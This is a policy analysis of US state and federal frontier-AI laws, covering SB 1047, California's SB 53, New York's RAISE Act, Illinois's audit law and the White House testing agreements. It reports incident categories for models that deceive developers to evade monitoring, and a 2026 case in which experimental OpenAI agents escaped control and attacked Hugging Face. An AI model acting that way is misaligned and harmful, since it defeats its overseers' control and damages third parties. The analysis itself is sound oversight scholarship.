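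CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in April to the Division's "ambiguous and ambitious purview" and said that certifications under penalty of perjury required an impractical degree of certainty. It also pointed out that developers had to judge whether a model was safe before training it, but could only find out by training and testing it. This was a good objection, and the committee largely accepted it when it removed the exemption for models that developers judged safe in advance.

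CalChamber argued that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, could not monitor everything that strangers did with them, let alone shut down every copy. Later amendments limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controlled. They also provided that nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would count as a developer. *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (Campus Technology, 2024) quoted Wiener as saying that the changes addressed the "core concerns" of industry leaders, though not every request.

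The bill still posed a difficulty for open models. It required developers' tests to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and barred developers from releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable. Since nobody can recall published weights, the case for releasing an open model would have had to rest much more on what it could do without safeguards. Supporters would say this is the right standard for an irreversible decision. The dispute is about when a company may publish its weights, and it would have existed even if the bill had not required audits or given the Attorney General access to documents.

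### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated September 29, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology and to rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. He also worried about curtailing innovation in California, which by his count had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

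His point about size was correct. Although the Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, the bill would still have excluded any model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch. But his point concerns which models the state should examine, not how closely it should examine them. The obvious remedy would be to cover some smaller models as well, which would give the state more access.

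The objection about high-risk settings makes more sense for software that screens job applicants or runs a power plant than for the harms this bill covers. If a general-purpose chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, it does so in an ordinary setting. To find out whether a chatbot can give that help, an official or auditor needs information about the model itself, regardless of how customers use it.

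Newsom's call for evidence is his most relevant point about access, and it mostly supports access. Records of dangerous-capability tests and an outsider's opinion of how well the developer ran them are the kind of evidence he said regulation should be based on. His reasoning is stronger against the restriction on release, which would have made developers liable for failing to meet a standard that nobody could yet define very well, but someone could accept that argument and still want the audits.

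Newsom's veto message did not mention audits or the Attorney General's access to documents. It mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, in describing the bill, and did not criticize it. Newsom may have had objections to these parts that he left out. He wrote that California must adopt safety protocols and have enforceable consequences for "bad actors", and he rejected the view that the state should leave the subject to the federal government. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards Newsom rejected mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That description omits the audits and the bar on release, but it fits much of SB 53, the narrower successor that Newsom signed a year later. In 2026, Illinois enacted the first law requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers.

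## California's SB 53: published frameworks and confidential summaries

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It leaves out the annual audit, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the $100 million cost condition that were in the vetoed SB 1047. It requires developers to publish some documents and send others to the state. A developer that finds its model dangerous can still release it, unless its own safety framework rules that out.

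### Two classes of developer

The California Legislature divided frontier developers by revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A lab owned by a big technology company therefore counts as large even if the lab earns little. A well-funded startup with few sales could train a frontier model and still face the lighter requirements for smaller developers.

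Developers in the lighter class must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must publish a short transparency report that gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. They don't have to disclose test results. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

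SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. Because of the last condition, an attack on a power grid probably falls outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model.

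### What the public can read

A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses outside assessors. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its September 11 analysis that developers only have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a company could presumably comply by writing that it seldom uses outside assessors.

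A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The main check on this is embarrassment, which may matter quite a lot to companies that advertise their caution.

In the transparency report, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. The report is due at or before release.

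Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see full versions on request, but SB 53 has no such clause. The five-year rule preserves evidence for later investigations, but officials would need another legal power, such as a subpoena, to obtain it.

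Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a false or misleading statement that was not reasonable and in good faith. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

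### What only the state receives

Developers often use a model internally before they release it, for instance to write code or do research. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are the only regular information the state gets about unreleased models, and they are confidential.

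By default, a developer submits a summary every three months, but it can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office in writing. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A developer that made no assessments would have nothing to summarize, but it couldn't easily avoid making them, because its framework must cover how it assesses internal use and it must follow that framework.

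Both classes of developer must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model weights, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

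A foreign government could steal the weights of a leading model without triggering a report, as long as nobody got hurt.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee gave the example of a company discovering that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. Before the weapon harms anyone, though, this case doesn't seem to fit any of the four kinds of incident, so the 24-hour duty might not apply.

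### What officials may do with the reports

The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The Office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymized totals.

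The internal-use summaries are subject to stricter limits. The Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause on passing reports to other bodies doesn't mention them. It's unclear whether an official at the Office who read an alarming summary could forward it to CAISI, the federal testing office.

Under SB 53, officials can't require developers to provide more information, such as the full assessment behind a summary, and they can't run their own tests on the model. An incident report needs to include only the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reason the incident qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend the report but doesn't have to.

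Employees can fill some of these gaps. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of SB 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law.

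### From the expert report to the September amendments

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. They were based on the work of the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after his veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group.

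The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and based its principles on "trust but verify". It argued that developers know the most about their models, so the state should let them manage the risks but require them to show their evidence. It drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. SB 53 includes several of the report's ideas, such as public risk disclosures and an incident reporting system that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for the public.

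The group also recommended assessments by third parties. In its July 16 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed to put this into practice through annual audits from 2030. An auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own framework. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), auditors would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. By September the audit clause had gone, along with much else:

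| Subject | Bill in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Power to update who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Assessments of internal use | Published, with redactions | Confidential summaries for the state |
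| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected |

The committee recorded one reason for narrowing the bill, "to address opposition concerns", and didn't explain each change. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributed the changes to technology industry lobbying.

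Losing the audits mattered most for government access. An auditor could have read internal records and told the Attorney General whether a company's public account matched them. Without audits, the state relies on the company's own account or on an employee willing to contradict it.

The power the Attorney General lost was limited. From 2027, the office could have updated the definition of a large developer every year, for example as training became more efficient, but it would have needed new legislation to cover companies that were poorly resourced or well behind the frontier. Now the Department of Technology makes annual recommendations, but only the Legislature can change the definition. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, lists this reliance on new legislation among its objections to copying SB 53 nationally. California's legislature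 passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can probably revise a definition fairly quickly, but Congress might take much longer.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says it empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. Singer and his co-author Cuéllar both worked on the governor's report, so they are not neutral judges. Their description fits that report better than it fits the law, which gives officials claims to verify but few ways to verify them. The paper itself calls for California to strengthen independent assessment and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

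### The first year

The Legislature noted in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Starting in 2026, a company could be fined for breaking the commitments in its framework.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of such a breach. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that's right, OpenAI may have broken its own framework, and perhaps the transparency-report duty as well. Outsiders could spot the possible breach because the commitment was public and they could see that the assessments hadn't been published. They couldn't take it to court, since only the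 Attorney General can sue for penalties. No penalty seems to have followed by early December.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state said that the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although it looks like the sort of event that a law on frontier AI risk should bring to the state's attention.

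The definitions make that conclusion understandable. No deaths or injuries were reported, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk, but a company deciding whether to report itself has little reason to read the clause so broadly.

The July 2025 wording would probably have covered the attack, because it counted any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and cleaning up after a break-in costs money. The September amendments therefore seem to have deprived the state of a report on the most prominent incident of the law's first year.

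Nobody outside the state government can tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the first annual totals are not due until 2027. The internal-use summaries are also confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI used its summaries to warn the Office of Emergency Services about escaping agents.

Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated by other means. His office subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued the company in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute.

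According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's allegations, but the office apparently learned that figure through its general investigative powers. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report only those events that met the high threshold.

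In August, before the suit, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### SB 813 and the return of the auditors

The Legislature considered outside assessment again in 2026 with SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and a companion bill, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In its July analysis of SB 813, the Assembly committee noted that several earlier California bills had included audit requirements, but none had become law with the requirement intact. It suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit an AI system and by what standards, citing a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent".

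That is a reasonable objection to requiring audits immediately, but a weaker one to the audit requirement that lawmakers removed from SB 53, which would have allowed more than four years to train auditors and write standards.

The two bills are meant to create the missing profession of AI auditor. The July version of SB 813 would have set up a commission to write two sets of standards, one for checking whether an AI system complies with state law and a stricter one for checking whether it goes well beyond that. Auditors with enough expertise could have become independent verification organizations and applied the stricter standards, much like the licensed assessors in the federal FRONTIER Act. The California Chamber objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every field that uses AI.

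The Legislature passed SB 813 on August 30, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, and Newsom signed it and AB 1405 on September 9. In a press release, Senator Jerry McNerney described the final version of SB 813 as a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, effective January 1, and said it codified one of the main recommendations of the governor's experts. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would be creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

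California will have registered auditors, but frontier developers won't have to hire them. If the Legislature had kept the audit requirement in SB 53, the registry would have been ready a year before the first audits.

Newsom now wants to go further than SB 53. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also have to report more incidents, and officials could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency.

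Mandatory independent testing would give outsiders access to the models themselves, which neither SB 53 nor SB 1047 provided. Whether it counted as compelled testing would depend on who chose the tester and the tests. These are only recommendations for now. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the Legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt them.

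## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

In June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk and let state officials read a developer's safety framework almost in full. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to replace most of its text with California's. In 2026 Illinois adopted much of the same text and added an annual outside audit, which California had twice considered but never enacted.

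### Two texts under one name

In New York, a governor who dislikes parts of a bill can sign it if the legislature agrees to amend it the following year. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on December 19, 2025, and lawmakers introduced the amending bill on January 6, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the amendments on March 27. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the June text and replaced it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

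| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Test records | Detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Officials entitled to the unredacted safety framework | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | None |
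| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the developer's own framework rules it out |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The June bill's rule on test records closely followed SB 1047's, and neither gave outsiders a right to see the records. The two state offices could ask only for the framework, which had to describe the testing procedure in detail, so officials would have learned how a company tested its models but not the results.

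Unlike under SB 1047, a company's refusal to hand over its framework could by itself have brought the maximum fine for a first violation, $10 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order the company to comply. The company couldn't have withheld trade secrets, because it could redact only what federal law required.

The ban on risky releases applied to "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a crime that the model committed with no meaningful human intervention. As in SB 1047, the developer judged the risk first and the Attorney General could challenge that judgment. The ban also covered a company's internal use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. But the June bill didn't require an outside audit,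 so even this stricter version relied on developers to test their own models honestly and well.

The June bill also covered some smaller models that a company had trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that this provision was aimed at companies like China's DeepSeek. But it might well not have applied to them, because the bill's duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models, and much of distillation's appeal is its low cost.

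The change to incident reporting may matter more. The June bill would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own initiative, or a critical failure of its safety controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents would probably have qualified under that bill, but it probably wouldn't under the rewritten law, which copies California's four kinds of incident.

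### Who asked for the rewrite

According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), people who had seen Hochul's draft proposal said it replaced the original bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53.

In her signing memorandum, Hochul wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair complaint about the ban on release, since the bill never defined an unreasonable risk, but a poor explanation for removing the duty to keep test records and officials' right to the full framework, which were among the bill's more specific provisions.

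Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the draft would remove key provisions the technology industry opposed. According to Lapowsky, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. A political committee funded by the same firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just launched an advertisement against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech for the rewrite, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.

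Bores, a supporter of the bill, had also recently raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign at a fundraiser. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

Much of the industry wanted a weaker bill, but there is little evidence that it asked for this text. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's draft went further than the group had sought. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce "patchwork policy".

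Legislators then won back some provisions, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) recounted. Hochul's draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but legislators restored the 72-hour deadline from their own bill. They also got a dedicated state office to oversee the law. A developer's framework must now describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording makes a vague description harder to defend, though the law sets no minimum standard for what the company does. The final law allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations, while the draft had capped all fines at $1 million.

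### What New York will require from January 2027

Large developers must register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The registration form, which the law calls a disclosure statement, covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. It doesn't have to include anything about the models. Developers must renew it every two years, and they share the cost of running the state office. After a hearing, the office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day, and the company would also owe its share of the office's costs.

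The published frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are much the same as in California, but New York's officials have slightly more power over the summaries. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion, so it could send an alarming one to CAISI. California's law leaves unclear whether its officials could do the same.

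Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from waiting to report until it finishes an internal investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent dangers is the same as California's. As in California, smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Attorney General can seek fines only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation.

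The new office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The RAISE Act doesn't give it the power to subpoena documents, inspect companies or test models. Each registered developer must name a person to receive the office's inquiries, but the Act doesn't compel a full answer.

The office can, however, make rules to implement the Act, and it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The Act's examples include more information after an incident and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Since anyone can already read the published frameworks, lawmakers presumably meant fuller copies. The office could therefore try to use rules to restore some of what the rewrite removed, such as access to unredacted frameworks and perhaps to test records. A developer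 could reply that the Act lets the office consider such requirements but not impose them. It would have a much stronger argument against a rule letting officials test its models, because the clause covers only reporting and publication.

How much the office learns will also depend on its staff. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, which was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but James's office has been publicizing an online portal where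 tech workers can report dangerous AI development.

### Illinois's annual audit

California's lawmakers had dropped audits from SB 53 to reduce opposition, but the idea met very little opposition in the Illinois legislature. SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

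Illinois's registration and incident reporting requirements, both similar to New York's, start on January 1, 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. This section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A different section covers incident reports, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

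The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. These materials would surely include the developer's test records, since the auditor couldn't otherwise tell whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act has no procedure for settling disputes about what is necessary. It sets a fine for failing to have an audit done but doesn't mention withholding documents from the auditor. The Attorney General could still argue that an audit done without the necessary documents doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

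**Independence.** Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But, as under SB 1047, the developer picks the auditor and can replace it the next year. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have one, but it's less clear whether a firm that also earns large consulting fees from the developer would.

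The Act neither requires nor entitles the auditor to test the model. An auditor who wanted to run tests could cite the ban on misleading statements. If a company says that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, an outsider may need to test the model to check that claim. The company could answer, as it could have under SB 1047, that "materials" means documents. It could add that the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. In most cases the auditor could judge good faith by reading the company's own test results.

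How deep the audit goes therefore depends on what the developer has promised. If a company's framework commits it to having outside biologists test every new model before release, the auditor would have to check that they did. A company that promises only to run whatever internal tests its staff consider appropriate could pass with a few weak ones. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but has no duty to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

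Under the Illinois Act, a developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary of the findings, within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can see the report on request, but "with redactions" on the same grounds, so this provision seems to add almost nothing. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General read the whole report. The Illinois Act nevertheless exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests. Its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain some in another way, perhaps by subpoena during an investigation.

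Illinois should still learn more from the redacted report than California or New York will learn from their own laws. The auditor has to state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, explain what information the audit covered, and sign the report. A developer could redact the details of a violation on security grounds but would have to justify the redaction, as in California.

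The Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may take a while. Like SB 1047, it doesn't tie the audit to the release of a model. A developer that skipped the audit would face a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Federal rules may eventually replace the Illinois audit. The state must designate federal laws or guidance that set equivalent or stricter standards, including for independent audits. A developer that follows them counts as complying with the Illinois Act to that extent. New York has a similar provision for incident reports, but it requires the developer to send the state a copy of whatever it sends to federal officials. Illinois has no such requirement, so a developer that followed the federal standards instead might not have to send its audit report to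 the state.

### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that 50 different sets of state rules would make compliance harder, especially for startups, and called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress passed one, he wanted federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

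- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies also had to consider whether they could withhold other grants from states that enforced such laws.
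- The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The order changed neither statute, since an executive order can't repeal or suspend a state law. New York's amendments and the entire Illinois Act also came after the order. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* that the effort to displace state laws would face legal hurdles, and they called its full effect uncertain.

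The order could still lead to a challenge to either law. Trump told the Commerce Secretary to identify state laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and nearly all the duties in the New York and Illinois laws are disclosure duties. He also told the task force to look for laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. New York's law covers any frontier model that is "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which in practice means any model sold nationwide. Both states could keep enforcing their laws unless a court accepted one of these arguments. An FCC standard would target the disclosure duties more directly, but it's doubtful that Congress has given the FCC authority over AI models.

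The grant conditions could stop a state from enforcing its law without a court ruling. A state that wanted the money might agree not to enforce the law while the grant lasted, and developers could then ignore it even though it had not been repealed. New York has shown no sign of agreeing to this, since it opened registration and announced its enforcement unit in November 2026.

The administration's best-known targets so far have been state laws on discrimination and fake nude images, not laws that give states access to information about catastrophic risks. In July 2026 a federal proposal singled out Colorado's discrimination law, which xAI had challenged in court, although the state had already repealed it, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In August the Justice Department backed xAI in another suit, over Minnesota's ban on AI tools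 that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

The White House still objects to state rules on frontier models. When Hochul announced her new office's first hire in September, a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy". Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that displaces state rules, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have proposed.

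## Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord: access by consent

While the Trump administration opposed state rules on frontier models, it was gaining access to those models through agreements with their developers. No American law requires a developer to let officials test a model, yet CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 extended this approach to the intelligence agencies. Ten days later, his Commerce Department showed what it could do to a developer that refused a request.

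### CAISI's testing agreements

The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. They let the government receive each company's major new models before and after public release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies.

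The agreements give officials much better access than any state law does. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI tested some models before their release. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is useful if the test questions are secret, as questions about nuclear weapons would be.

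But developers supply these versions "frequently" rather than always, and NIST describes no way to require them. If CAISI finds a problem, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements".

The public learns very little from this federal testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about tests and results. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed, days after Trump signed the June order. California, by contrast, gets published documents but no tests.

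### What section 3 of the order provides

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Executive Order 14409 was largely a response, and most of it concerns cyber defense. Section 3, which covers access to models, gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, 60 days to set up two things. NIST, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary.

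The agencies first had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials. The agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know the threshold when it starts training a model.

The measure covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Biden's reporting duty, since revoked, also covered biological weapons and self-replication.

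The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. According to the order's text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer would be able to do three things under it:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
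- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on September 1 and to everyone on October 1. Government access could begin on August 2, about two months before the public could use the model. But 30 days is the maximum, and there is no minimum. A company that gave officials access on August 30 would also meet the terms, though officials would have only two days before the partner release, which is very little time to test a frontier model.

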